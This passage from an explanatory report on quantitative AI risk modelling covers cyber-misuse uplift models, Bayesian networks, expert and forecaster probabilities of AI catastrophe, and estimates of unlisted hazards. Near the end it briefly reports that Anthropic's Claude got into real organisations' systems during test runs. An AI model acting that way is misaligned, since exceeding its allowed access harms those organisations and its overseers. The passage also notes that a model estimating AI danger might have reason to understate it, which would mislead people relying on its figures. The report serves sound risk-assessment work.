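2. Ask this twice, once for harm from the system doing something well and once for harm from it failing. A fuller assessment also looks at pairs of aspects.
3. Trace each hazard forward to a harm, and trace known harms back to their possible sources.
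4. Give each harm one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. The likelihood levels run from odds of between 1:1 and 1:10 down to less than one in a trillion.
5. Look up the combination in a table that converts it to a risk level from 0 to 9.

A search of this kind might have helped the owner think of the vendor's new model before March, because going through the affordances would have required her to ask what the assistant runs on and who can change it. But Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. They describe their aim as "a mediocre answer to the right question", and chose breadth over depth.

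The bands are broad to avoid false precision. To choose one, the assessor still breaks the scenario into steps and might, for example, multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If team members disagree, they compare their reasons and then use the highest remaining estimate.

The results go into a report card that shows the highest risk level found for each group of aspects and for the whole system. This keeps a serious scenario from being hidden in an average, but it leaves out the combined risk from several scenarios. If ten independent scenarios each have a 5% chance of causing the same severe harm, the chance of at least one is about 40%, while the report card would show the level for 5%. A second output counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so a careful reader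 could notice the problem but would have to calculate the combined probability themselves.

### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, does produce totals. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe its method, which they developed on cyberattacks:

1. **Choose scenarios.** They combine types of attacker, target and attack. Their example categories allow 560 combinations, which they cut down by asking what has happened before, what is realistic and where AI would help most.
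2. **Break each scenario into factors.** Annual damage is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. They split the chance of success into the stages of an attack, joined by gates like those in a fault tree.
3. **Estimate a baseline without AI,** from past incidents and other records. An outside expert reviews every number.
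4. **Pick indicators of what AI can do.** So far these are benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test tasks, which the researchers rank by difficulty.
5. **Estimate the uplift,** the change that AI makes to each factor. For a given benchmark task, they ask experts what the factor would be if this were the hardest task that an attacker's AI could reliably solve.
6. **Simulate.** A computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's range, calculates the damage and repeats this many times across the experts. The result is a spread of possible totals. This is called Monte Carlo simulation.

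Because the factors multiply, a modest increase in each can greatly increase the total. Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 in damage. The annual damage is $20 million. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the annual damage rises to about $101 million, or about five times as much.

The fifth step gives a curve instead of a single estimate. When a new model comes out, one can test it on the benchmark and read the estimated risk off the curve without going back to the experts. This works only until models can solve the whole benchmark, because after that a more capable model gets the same score and therefore the same risk estimate.

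An OR gate normally has an extra "leak" term for causes outside the model. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, though they don't claim to have included every path. If the owner thought that a pharmacist's check could fail for some unlisted reason 2% of the time, her 10% would become 1 − 0.98 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 12%. Murray and colleagues also warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so the method probably underestimates risks in which a few enormous losses make up most of the damage.

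### Nine models of cyber misuse

A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Its indicators are two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the uplift for one scenario. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers also had a language model answer in the role of several invented experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

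In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. An AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise it significantly further. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

The seven out of nine is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a difference. They also assumed that attackers had full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, regardless of the developer's safeguards. Several of the attacks rely on deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests, so the experts had to extrapolate from results on puzzles and software flaws. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

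The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts. The two groups differed more on quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the language model often predicted a much smaller uplift. Its estimate of the total risk was therefore lower, by a margin that grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. Its range was also narrower. Most of the nine models rest on simulated experts, so if the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, their totals for highly capable AI are lower than human experts would have given, and their ranges are narrower.

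That wouldn't show that the humans are right. In earlier checks, Murray and colleagues found that the language model's uplift estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points between the two benchmarks. This is evidence that the estimates are consistent, but they could still be wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, also points to a circularity in using language models to estimate the dangers of language models. This circularity would be most troubling if a model had some reason to understate the danger.

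### When steps succeed together

Multiplying the chances of several steps gives the right answer if each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. People often supply the overall chance of each step instead, and this is correct only if the steps are independent. Take four steps that each succeed half the time:

| | If the steps are independent | If they always succeed or fail together |
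|---|---|---|
| All four succeed | 6% | 50% |
| At least one succeeds | 94% | 50% |

An attack that needs all four steps is eight times as likely to succeed in the right-hand column. An attack that needs only one of four alternative routes is less likely to succeed there, so assuming independence can make an estimate too low or too high.

AI systems are probably closer to the right-hand column than most machines are. A model that is good at one stage of an attack tends to be good at the others, because the same general ability helps with all of them. For this reason, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says that most current models assume independence and that evidence rarely justifies this. It explains that modellers keep making the assumption because they would otherwise have to estimate the relationship between each pair of factors, and five factors have 10 pairs while ten have 45. Murray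 and colleagues do ask for the chance of success at each stage given success in the earlier ones. But they don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although they say that more people could be expected to try an attack that works more often.

Rasmussen's team had a similar problem with backup systems that a single cause could disable. For some of these systems, the team calculated the probability of failure under independence and under complete dependence, then took the geometric mean of the two. For the four steps, this would give √(0.0625 × 0.5), or 18%. The geometric mean is convenient, but no evidence supports choosing it. It is better to find out what the steps have in common.

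### Bayesian networks

At the pharmacy, the common cause might be a queue. The 50% in the owner's tree came from customers in general, but the parents who matter are those whose dangerous answer nobody corrected, and many of them will have come at a busy time. Suppose a fifth of questions arrive in busy hours, and that within busy hours and within quiet hours the two steps are independent:

| | Busy hours | Quiet hours | Overall |
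|---|---|---|---|
| No pharmacist corrects a dangerous answer | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| The parent follows it | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Both | 27% | 2% | 7% |

The overall chances of the two steps are the same as before, but the chance of both is 7% instead of 5%, so her estimate rises from 0.040 severe injuries a year to 0.056. She can also calculate that if a parent has followed an uncorrected dangerous answer, the chance that it happened in a busy hour is (0.2 × 27%) ÷ 7%, or 77%.

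This is a small Bayesian network. Each variable is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Evidence about one node can be used to update the probabilities at the others through Bayes' theorem. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, although fairly simple ones.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using larger networks to determine when an AI model has crossed a threshold set by its developer or a regulator. Most developers now define these thresholds in words, such as "meaningful uplift" to an attacker, which two assessors may interpret differently. A few have used numbers. Under an early draft of OpenAI's framework, a model was high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key cyber operations.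 The company later dropped this figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

In their proposal, some nodes would describe the AI, such as how convincing its messages are. Others would describe attackers and defences, such as how well filters catch fraudulent messages. A final node would give the chance that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. The network could draw on test results, incident reports and expert opinion. An expert's opinion would count as a certain number of imaginary observations, as the beta priors did for the rate of severe errors. Users could change one node at a time to see which new capability would bring the AI closest to the threshold, or which defence would move it furthest away.

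Jackson and colleagues illustrate the idea with phishing and describe several difficulties. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and companies that sell security products may exaggerate the threats they report. Attackers and defenders change their methods, so a network's structure needs regular updates as well as its numbers. Its tables grow quickly, since a node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows. The arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so it has trouble representing an attack that leads to a better defence, which then leads to a different attack. People must also decide what they will tolerate before the final node can give the chance that the risk is intolerable.

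There is also no record of catastrophes to check such a network against. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial tests, such as whether it agrees with the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and whether it would have predicted recent incidents from earlier data. They also suggest checking whether the network leaves out important variables, which is the closed-list problem again.

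### Scenario sums as lower bounds

A sum over scenarios omits any hazard that isn't listed, as the owner's earlier total of 4.5% did. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* concluded that many current methods give something like a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound is good enough for finding the largest known danger or comparing two safeguards, but it is much less useful for showing that a system is safe, which requires an upper bound. There is also no agreed test of when a set of scenarios is large enough, even for cyberattacks, where analysts have detailed catalogues of methods. For a loss of human control over AI, they have no past cases from which to start a catalogue.

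Murray and colleagues say that SaferAI's way of choosing scenarios favours kinds of attack that have happened before and may miss new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking a new kind of target by a new method. They think this is acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months, because new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over that period. This argument weakens if the forecast covers a longer period or AI progress speeds up.

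Calling the sum a lower bound also assumes that the estimates for the individual scenarios are not too high. The cyber study calculates the damage if every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI, and most risk models of this kind assume that defenders don't adapt. Both assumptions could raise the estimates. Leaving out scenarios lowers the total, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The owner's 0.056 has the same weakness. It covers one route to injury and leaves out adults, delayed treatment and everything she hasn't thought of, but it may still be too high if the true chance of severe injury at the last step is 0.5% instead of 5%.

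Adding detail to a scenario doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, but the more finely a modeller divides a scenario, the more real possibilities the model leaves out. An expert who judges directly whether an attacker will get into a network can allow for routes that aren't in the model. Workshop participants were sceptical that current data could support very detailed models, and some preferred to combine several rough ones.

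### Why model at all?

The best argument for these models is that other people can check them. If one expert says that AI makes cyberattacks "significantly" worse and another disagrees, they may never find out why. If both fill in the same model, they might find that they agree on the chance of success but differ tenfold on the number of attackers. Critics can also compare a model's prediction, such as a tenfold rise in damage, with the next year's losses. Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer could catch errors in a model. They secretly falsified three of its twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This was only one reviewer, but the same test would be impossible on a total given without explanation.

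Rankings may also survive when totals don't. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, two models can disagree widely about annual damage and still agree about which measures would reduce it most. The owner can try this with her two versions of the pharmacy model. She considers a second pharmacist who would make busy hours as safe as quiet ones, a filter that blocks half of all dangerous answers, and a warning that persuades one parent in ten not to follow the advice:

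| Measure | Severe injuries a year, steps independent | Severe injuries a year, busy hours modelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| Warning | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| Filter | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Second pharmacist | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The order is the same in both columns. If the chance of injury at the last step were ten times too high, the total would be wrong but the order would stay the same, because the error affects every row equally. An error in a step that only some of the measures change could alter the order. If 5% of questions arrived in busy hours instead of 20%, the second pharmacist would cut injuries by 38% and the filter would cut them by half, so the filter would come first. The owner should therefore count customers by the hour before hiring anyone, since this is cheap and could change her choice.

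Other industries don't rely on the total alone. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) find that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilities with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. The researchers would like the same for advanced AI, but developers can't yet give firm guarantees about a model whose inner workings they don't understand. The owner can instead set a requirement that is enforced outside the model. For example, ordinary software could hold back every answer that gives a dose for a child until a pharmacist approves it. Engineers can test that software without understanding the model, and the rule covers wrong doses whatever their cause, including a change of model in March. The rule would not catch an answer that gives no dose but wrongly tells a parent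 that a child doesn't need a doctor.

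## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

The last figure in the owner's tree, a 5% chance of severe injury once a parent follows a dangerous answer, was a guess. She could instead ask people who treat children with such injuries for their estimates. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining such judgements as numbers. AI catastrophes have no past cases, so nearly every published probability for them comes from asking people or, more recently, AI models.

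### From question to pooled answer

One common procedure is the IDEA protocol, short for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, give instructions for running it. Suppose the owner recruits three children's pharmacists. She would proceed roughly like this:

1. She words the question so that everyone reads it the same way: "A parent follows a dangerous answer from the assistant. What is the chance that the child spends a night in hospital because of it?"
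2. Each pharmacist looks into the question alone, then privately gives a lowest plausible figure, a highest plausible figure and a best guess. Considering both ends first is meant to reduce anchoring (sticking close to the first number that comes to mind) and overconfidence, which shows up as ranges that are too narrow.
3. She shows everyone the answers without names, and the group discusses the reasons for them. This brings out evidence that only one person had, as well as misunderstandings of the question.
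4. Each pharmacist privately gives a second set of figures. Because these are anonymous too, a junior pharmacist can contradict a professor, and the professor can change her mind without embarrassment.
5. The owner combines the second answers with a formula, so the most talkative person gets no extra weight.

Suppose the best guesses in the first round are 0.5%, 5% and 60%. In the discussion, the group learns that the third pharmacist had counted every visit to an emergency department, and she lowers her figure to 20%. The other two keep theirs. The highest estimate is still 40 times the lowest, which the protocol allows. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues in biotechnology, sought agreement on what terms meant but not on the scores.

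Some versions add a fourth question about how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the two limits. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* used this question in a study of natural resource management. Without it, experts' ranges are hard to compare, because one expert may intend a range to contain the truth half the time and another nine times in ten.

The owner also has to decide whom to ask. *Expert Status and Performance* asked experts five to ten factual questions from their own field and compared their answers with the true values. The experts broadly agreed on who among them was best, but these rankings poorly predicted who answered accurately. She might include a few questions whose answers she can check, such as how many children the local hospital treated for medicine overdoses last year.

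### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

The three final answers are 0.5%, 5% and 20%. The simplest way to pool them is to take their average, 8.5%. Another is to convert each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), and take the geometric mean:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₖ)^(1/k)

Here the odds are about 0.005, 0.053 and 0.25. Their geometric mean is 0.040, which converts back to a probability of 3.9%. In the version of the owner's tree that allows for busy hours, parents follow about 1.1 uncorrected dangerous answers a year, so the choice of formula matters:

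| Pooling method | Chance of severe injury | Severe injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 8.5% | 0.095 |
| Median | 5% | 0.056 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 3.9% | 0.044 |

If the owner thinks that one of the pharmacists is right but has no idea which, the sum rule gives her the plain average. If she thinks all three are reading the same evidence with random errors that multiply or divide the odds, the geometric mean makes more sense. It also has the advantage that if a new study leads every pharmacist to double their odds, the pooled odds double too, which isn't generally true of the plain average. But a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other pharmacists think. The median resists extreme answers at both ends, and would stay at 5% if the third pharmacist went back to 60%.

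Some analysts adjust the pooled figure as well. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites evidence that people overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and that pooled forecasts show the second bias too. A common correction is to raise the pooled odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, the 3.9% becomes 0.8%. Analysts can tune the power on questions whose answers they know. For a catastrophe with no comparable record, no evidence supports the correction, which can change the estimate fivefold.

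### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other. AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and rewards for good arguments.

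By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other AI questions, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

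This is not a strong reason to trust the experts' higher estimates of extinction, because the four questions were all about how fast AI would improve, and one mistake about the pace of progress could make all four answers wrong. Over the full 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports pooling forecasts, but it was not clearly more accurate than a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

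### Sceptics and worriers

FRI tried again in April and May 2023, this time with 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, started with a median probability of 0.1% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The 11 concerned participants started at 25%. The project lasted eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. At the end, the median was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned participants.

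The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would, on average, close only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups' forecasts. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of what had happened to large mammals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. However, the groups were fairly close on the chance that AI would do humanity severe harm of some kind within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

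Pooling doesn't settle a disagreement this wide, because the result depends heavily on the pooling method. The plain average of the two starting medians is 12.6%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.8%.

### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a regular survey of experts from industry, universities and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the survey, with 339 experts. Most of its questions concern nearer and more measurable things, such as AI's share of American electricity use, but the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 (FRI, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

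The panel also gave estimates for different rates of AI progress. The median expert gave 1% by 2050 if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 5% if by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Experts thought fast progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

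They considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert put the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. These forecasts are more useful than the 2% for checking the panel's accuracy, because some may prove right or wrong within a few years.

A median can hide a minority's high estimates. If the highest 49% of the panel's answers had all been 90%, the median would still have been 2%.

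### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. FRI asks four models that score highest on an index of general ability for a probability each and reports the median (FRI, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The first four were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, reads sources and writes a short rationale, and FRI repeats the exercise weekly (FRI, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

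On 10 September, the models' median forecast for a catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause that kills at least 10% of the population was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The 2050 forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). FRI also asked each model to assume that AI abilities would grow faster over the next six months than it had predicted, with a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. This assumption raised the 2030 forecasts by a factor of about 1.4.

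These are the main results so far:

| Who and when | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI directly causes the death of over 10% of people | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
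| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI is the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |

The best argument for AIRO is that models now forecast well. In July 2026, one matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's own test. Models can also answer hundreds of questions without tiring. But ForecastBench can only score questions whose outcomes are known, so matching superforecasters there is only weak evidence that models can forecast as far ahead as 2050.

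Asking AI about the danger of AI is also circular, as it was with the simulated experts in SaferAI's cyber models. The four AI models learned from human writing about AI risk and can look up more of it, including the expert panel's figures, so agreement between them and the panel would be weak evidence that either is right. All four come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so their errors may well have common causes.

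### "More than 10%"

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported that the post followed a colleague's resignation over similar concerns. By the next day, Maxwell (2026) had omitted "more than" from the headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, but the article added that Hubinger considered current risks low and that the figure applied without proper safeguards. A probability that assumes proper safeguards are missing differs from an overall probability, which must also account for the possibility that they are in place.

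Hubinger gave a probability of more than 10% to human extinction within a decade, while the panel's median expert gave 2% to the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050. The different definitions make the gap wider, because extinction is a much more extreme event and a decade ends long before 2050. If Hubinger's figure is an overall probability, he and the median expert really disagree.

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects estimates of "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe, that go as high as 99.99%. Some people use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, gave 10% to 20% but called all such figures wild guesses. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, also thought any figure was a wild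 guess, but said doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, questions whether exchanging these numbers helps anyone decide what to do. He describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want that power in mainframes or laptops. Even an accurate forecast would not have prevented it from planning for the wrong products. Similarly, a regulator who accepted Hubinger's 10% would still not know which safeguard to require.

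### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against using such numbers in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is by induction from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no similar cases. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

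A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end civilisation, but scientists can use physics and data on thousands of smaller impacts to estimate how often a large one will hit Earth. For AI, the unknowns concern technology and politics, where there is no comparable theory.

That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They note that in the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at almost zero. The participants' written explanations contained stories, such as one about an AI that cools the planet to make computers run faster, but no quantitative models of how powerful AI would cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform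 the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of a probability that nobody can justify to those affected. They don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and they support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. Narayanan is also one of the researchers behind FRI's expert panel.

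### Decisions and track records

Forecasters have two main replies. One is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Ezra Karger, who helped run the 2022 tournament, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that policy debates already rest on assumptions about how likely disasters are, so people should state them. Suppose the pharmacy's owner refuses to estimate the chance of severe injury, but also turns down a filter that costs €2,000 a year and would halve the number of severe injuries. If she values preventing a severe injury at €500,000, she is acting as if she expects fewer than 0.008 of them a year, an estimate her pharmacists could object to if she stated it.

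This shows that choices commit people to rough bounds, but not that they have grounds for those bounds or that a government needs anything more precise. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help under a range of estimates, including a negligible one. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement about probability. A reader commenting on their essay made a similar point, that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

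The other reply is that forecasters have track records. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes four large forecasting tournaments on geopolitical events that an American intelligence agency funded between 2011 and 2015. Many of these events were unique too, and some people forecast them consistently well. However, Hadshar, in a post written with FRI, cautions that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to AI or to the distant future.

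Rare events also make it hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones by their scores. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that doesn't happen gets a squared error of 0.0001, and one who gives 0.1% gets 0.000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the first forecast may be ten times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion questions to be confident that squared-error scores would identify the better forecaster, or about a hundred million with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

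Their conclusion that nobody could detect such overestimation in practice is too strong. Both figures come from comparing total scores, to which the rare events contribute very little. One can instead look only at the questions where the cautious forecaster said 1%. About 0.5% of those events would happen, and roughly 2,000 such questions would usually be enough to show that 1% was too high.

An easier case is a forecaster who says 1% each time when the true rate is 0.1%. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 independent questions with no occurrence to reject 1% in favour of 0.1%. Even if 0.1% is correct, there is a 26% chance that at least one event will occur in those 300 questions and the test will fail to reject 1%. Rejecting 0.1% in favour of 0.01% takes about 3,000 questions with no occurrence.

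An active forecaster could answer 300 questions about bank failures or coups, but it would be harder to find 300 independent questions about AI catastrophes. Asking about every year up to 2050 wouldn't provide them, because all the answers depend on the same few facts about how AI develops.

### Wording and unlisted pathways

Small changes to a question can change the answers more than months of argument did in the 2022 tournament. The organisers also surveyed college graduates, whose median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample the probabilities of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so it doesn't show which change mattered.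 Experts who have already thought about the question may be less affected, but these surveys didn't test that.

Asking people for a probability can also affect their estimate. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, an FRI post about improving the tournament's methods, people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked to think about the possibility.

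Analysts can misread the wording as well. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute had to revise an early result from its expert panel because the question had asked people to predict other people's later judgements. Someone who expects 25% of a panel in 2030 to call progress "rapid" hasn't given a 25% probability that progress will be rapid. She may be quite sure that it won't be, and that a quarter of the panel will be wrong.

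Unlike the scenario sums in a risk model, a question about the whole event can cover pathways nobody has listed, but it is doubtful that people take these into account. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. When they removed several branches, people should have moved the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Later experiments found that naming the parts of an event, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to raise the total probability that people give it. An expert who is asked about "any catastrophe from AI" may therefore think of two or three routes and answer only for those, while a list of 20 routes may push the total too high.

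Separate estimates for individual AI risks can imply a high combined probability. In a survey for *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk separately, assuming no new action to reduce them over five years. They put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 (University of Queensland, 2026). If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be over 85%. FRI's panel gave at most a one in four chance that AI would cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031.

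The definitions explain part of the difference. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, which includes some harms that FRI's question did not. The 24 risks also overlap (one cyberattack might count under several), so the true total could be much closer to the probability of the largest single risk, about 21%. The response scale may also have affected the answers, because the experts assessed five levels of harm for each risk, and someone with no firm view who spread their probability evenly would give catastrophe 20%.

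The owner can check for this with little effort. She could ask half of a larger group of pharmacists for the chance that the assistant contributes to any severe injury in its first year. She could ask the other half separately for the chance that it contributes to a severe injury through a wrong dose, a missed interaction, delayed care or anything else. If the second group's answers add up to three times the first group's, at least one group's figure depends heavily on how she asked.

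## Allowing for hazards nobody has listed

A pharmacist who gives a separate figure for "anything else" has to estimate the risk from hazards she can't name. She could guess, but records of past incidents sometimes show roughly how much a list leaves out. A team can lengthen the list by imagining possible accidents or studying how people control the system. An analyst can also add an allowance for the chance that the whole analysis is wrong.

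### Estimating how much is missing

During the Second World War, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good needed to estimate the chance of meeting something new while they were breaking German ciphers. Their estimator uses only a count of the kinds that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ (kinds that have appeared once) ÷ (cases so far)

Suppose the vendor collects 400 incident reports from all the pharmacies that use its assistant and sorts them by cause. Some causes, such as an old leaflet, appear dozens of times, but 18 appear only once. The chance that the next report will have a new cause is about 18 ÷ 400, or 4.5%.

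This is because 18 of the 400 reports have a cause that appears in none of the other 399, so 4.5% of the reports would have surprised someone who had read all the others. The next report should have about the same chance of being a surprise. If another 10 causes appear exactly twice, the usual approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 1.5% to 7.5% for that chance. The owner now has a data-based probability for the catch-all, but she still lacks its likelihood.

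However, the 4.5% applies only to the next report, and staff can't report a wrong answer that nobody noticed. The completeness of an incident log therefore depends on how thoroughly people search for incidents. In late July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its model Claude had got into real organisations' systems. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, dates the earliest to April.

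The estimate also depends on how finely the vendor sorts the reports. If the vendor uses five broad causes, each with dozens of reports, no cause appears only once and the estimate is zero. If it also sorts by the medicine, the customer's age and the wording of the question, nearly every report is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. The owner can't compare two vendors' figures unless both vendors sort reports the same way.

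The formula assumes that reports are independent and come from an unchanging source. A single fault that produces 30 reports in a week makes the log look more complete than it is. Once the vendor replaces the model in March, the old log may be a poor guide to how the new model fails.

The estimate's biggest gap is that it ignores severity. The unseen 4.5% could consist of misspelt brand names or of fatal doses. A cause behind one report in 100,000 adds only 0.001 percentage points to the estimate, even if it kills someone every time. The formula also fails for catastrophes that have never happened, because with no reports to sort it gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

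### A lower bound on hallucination

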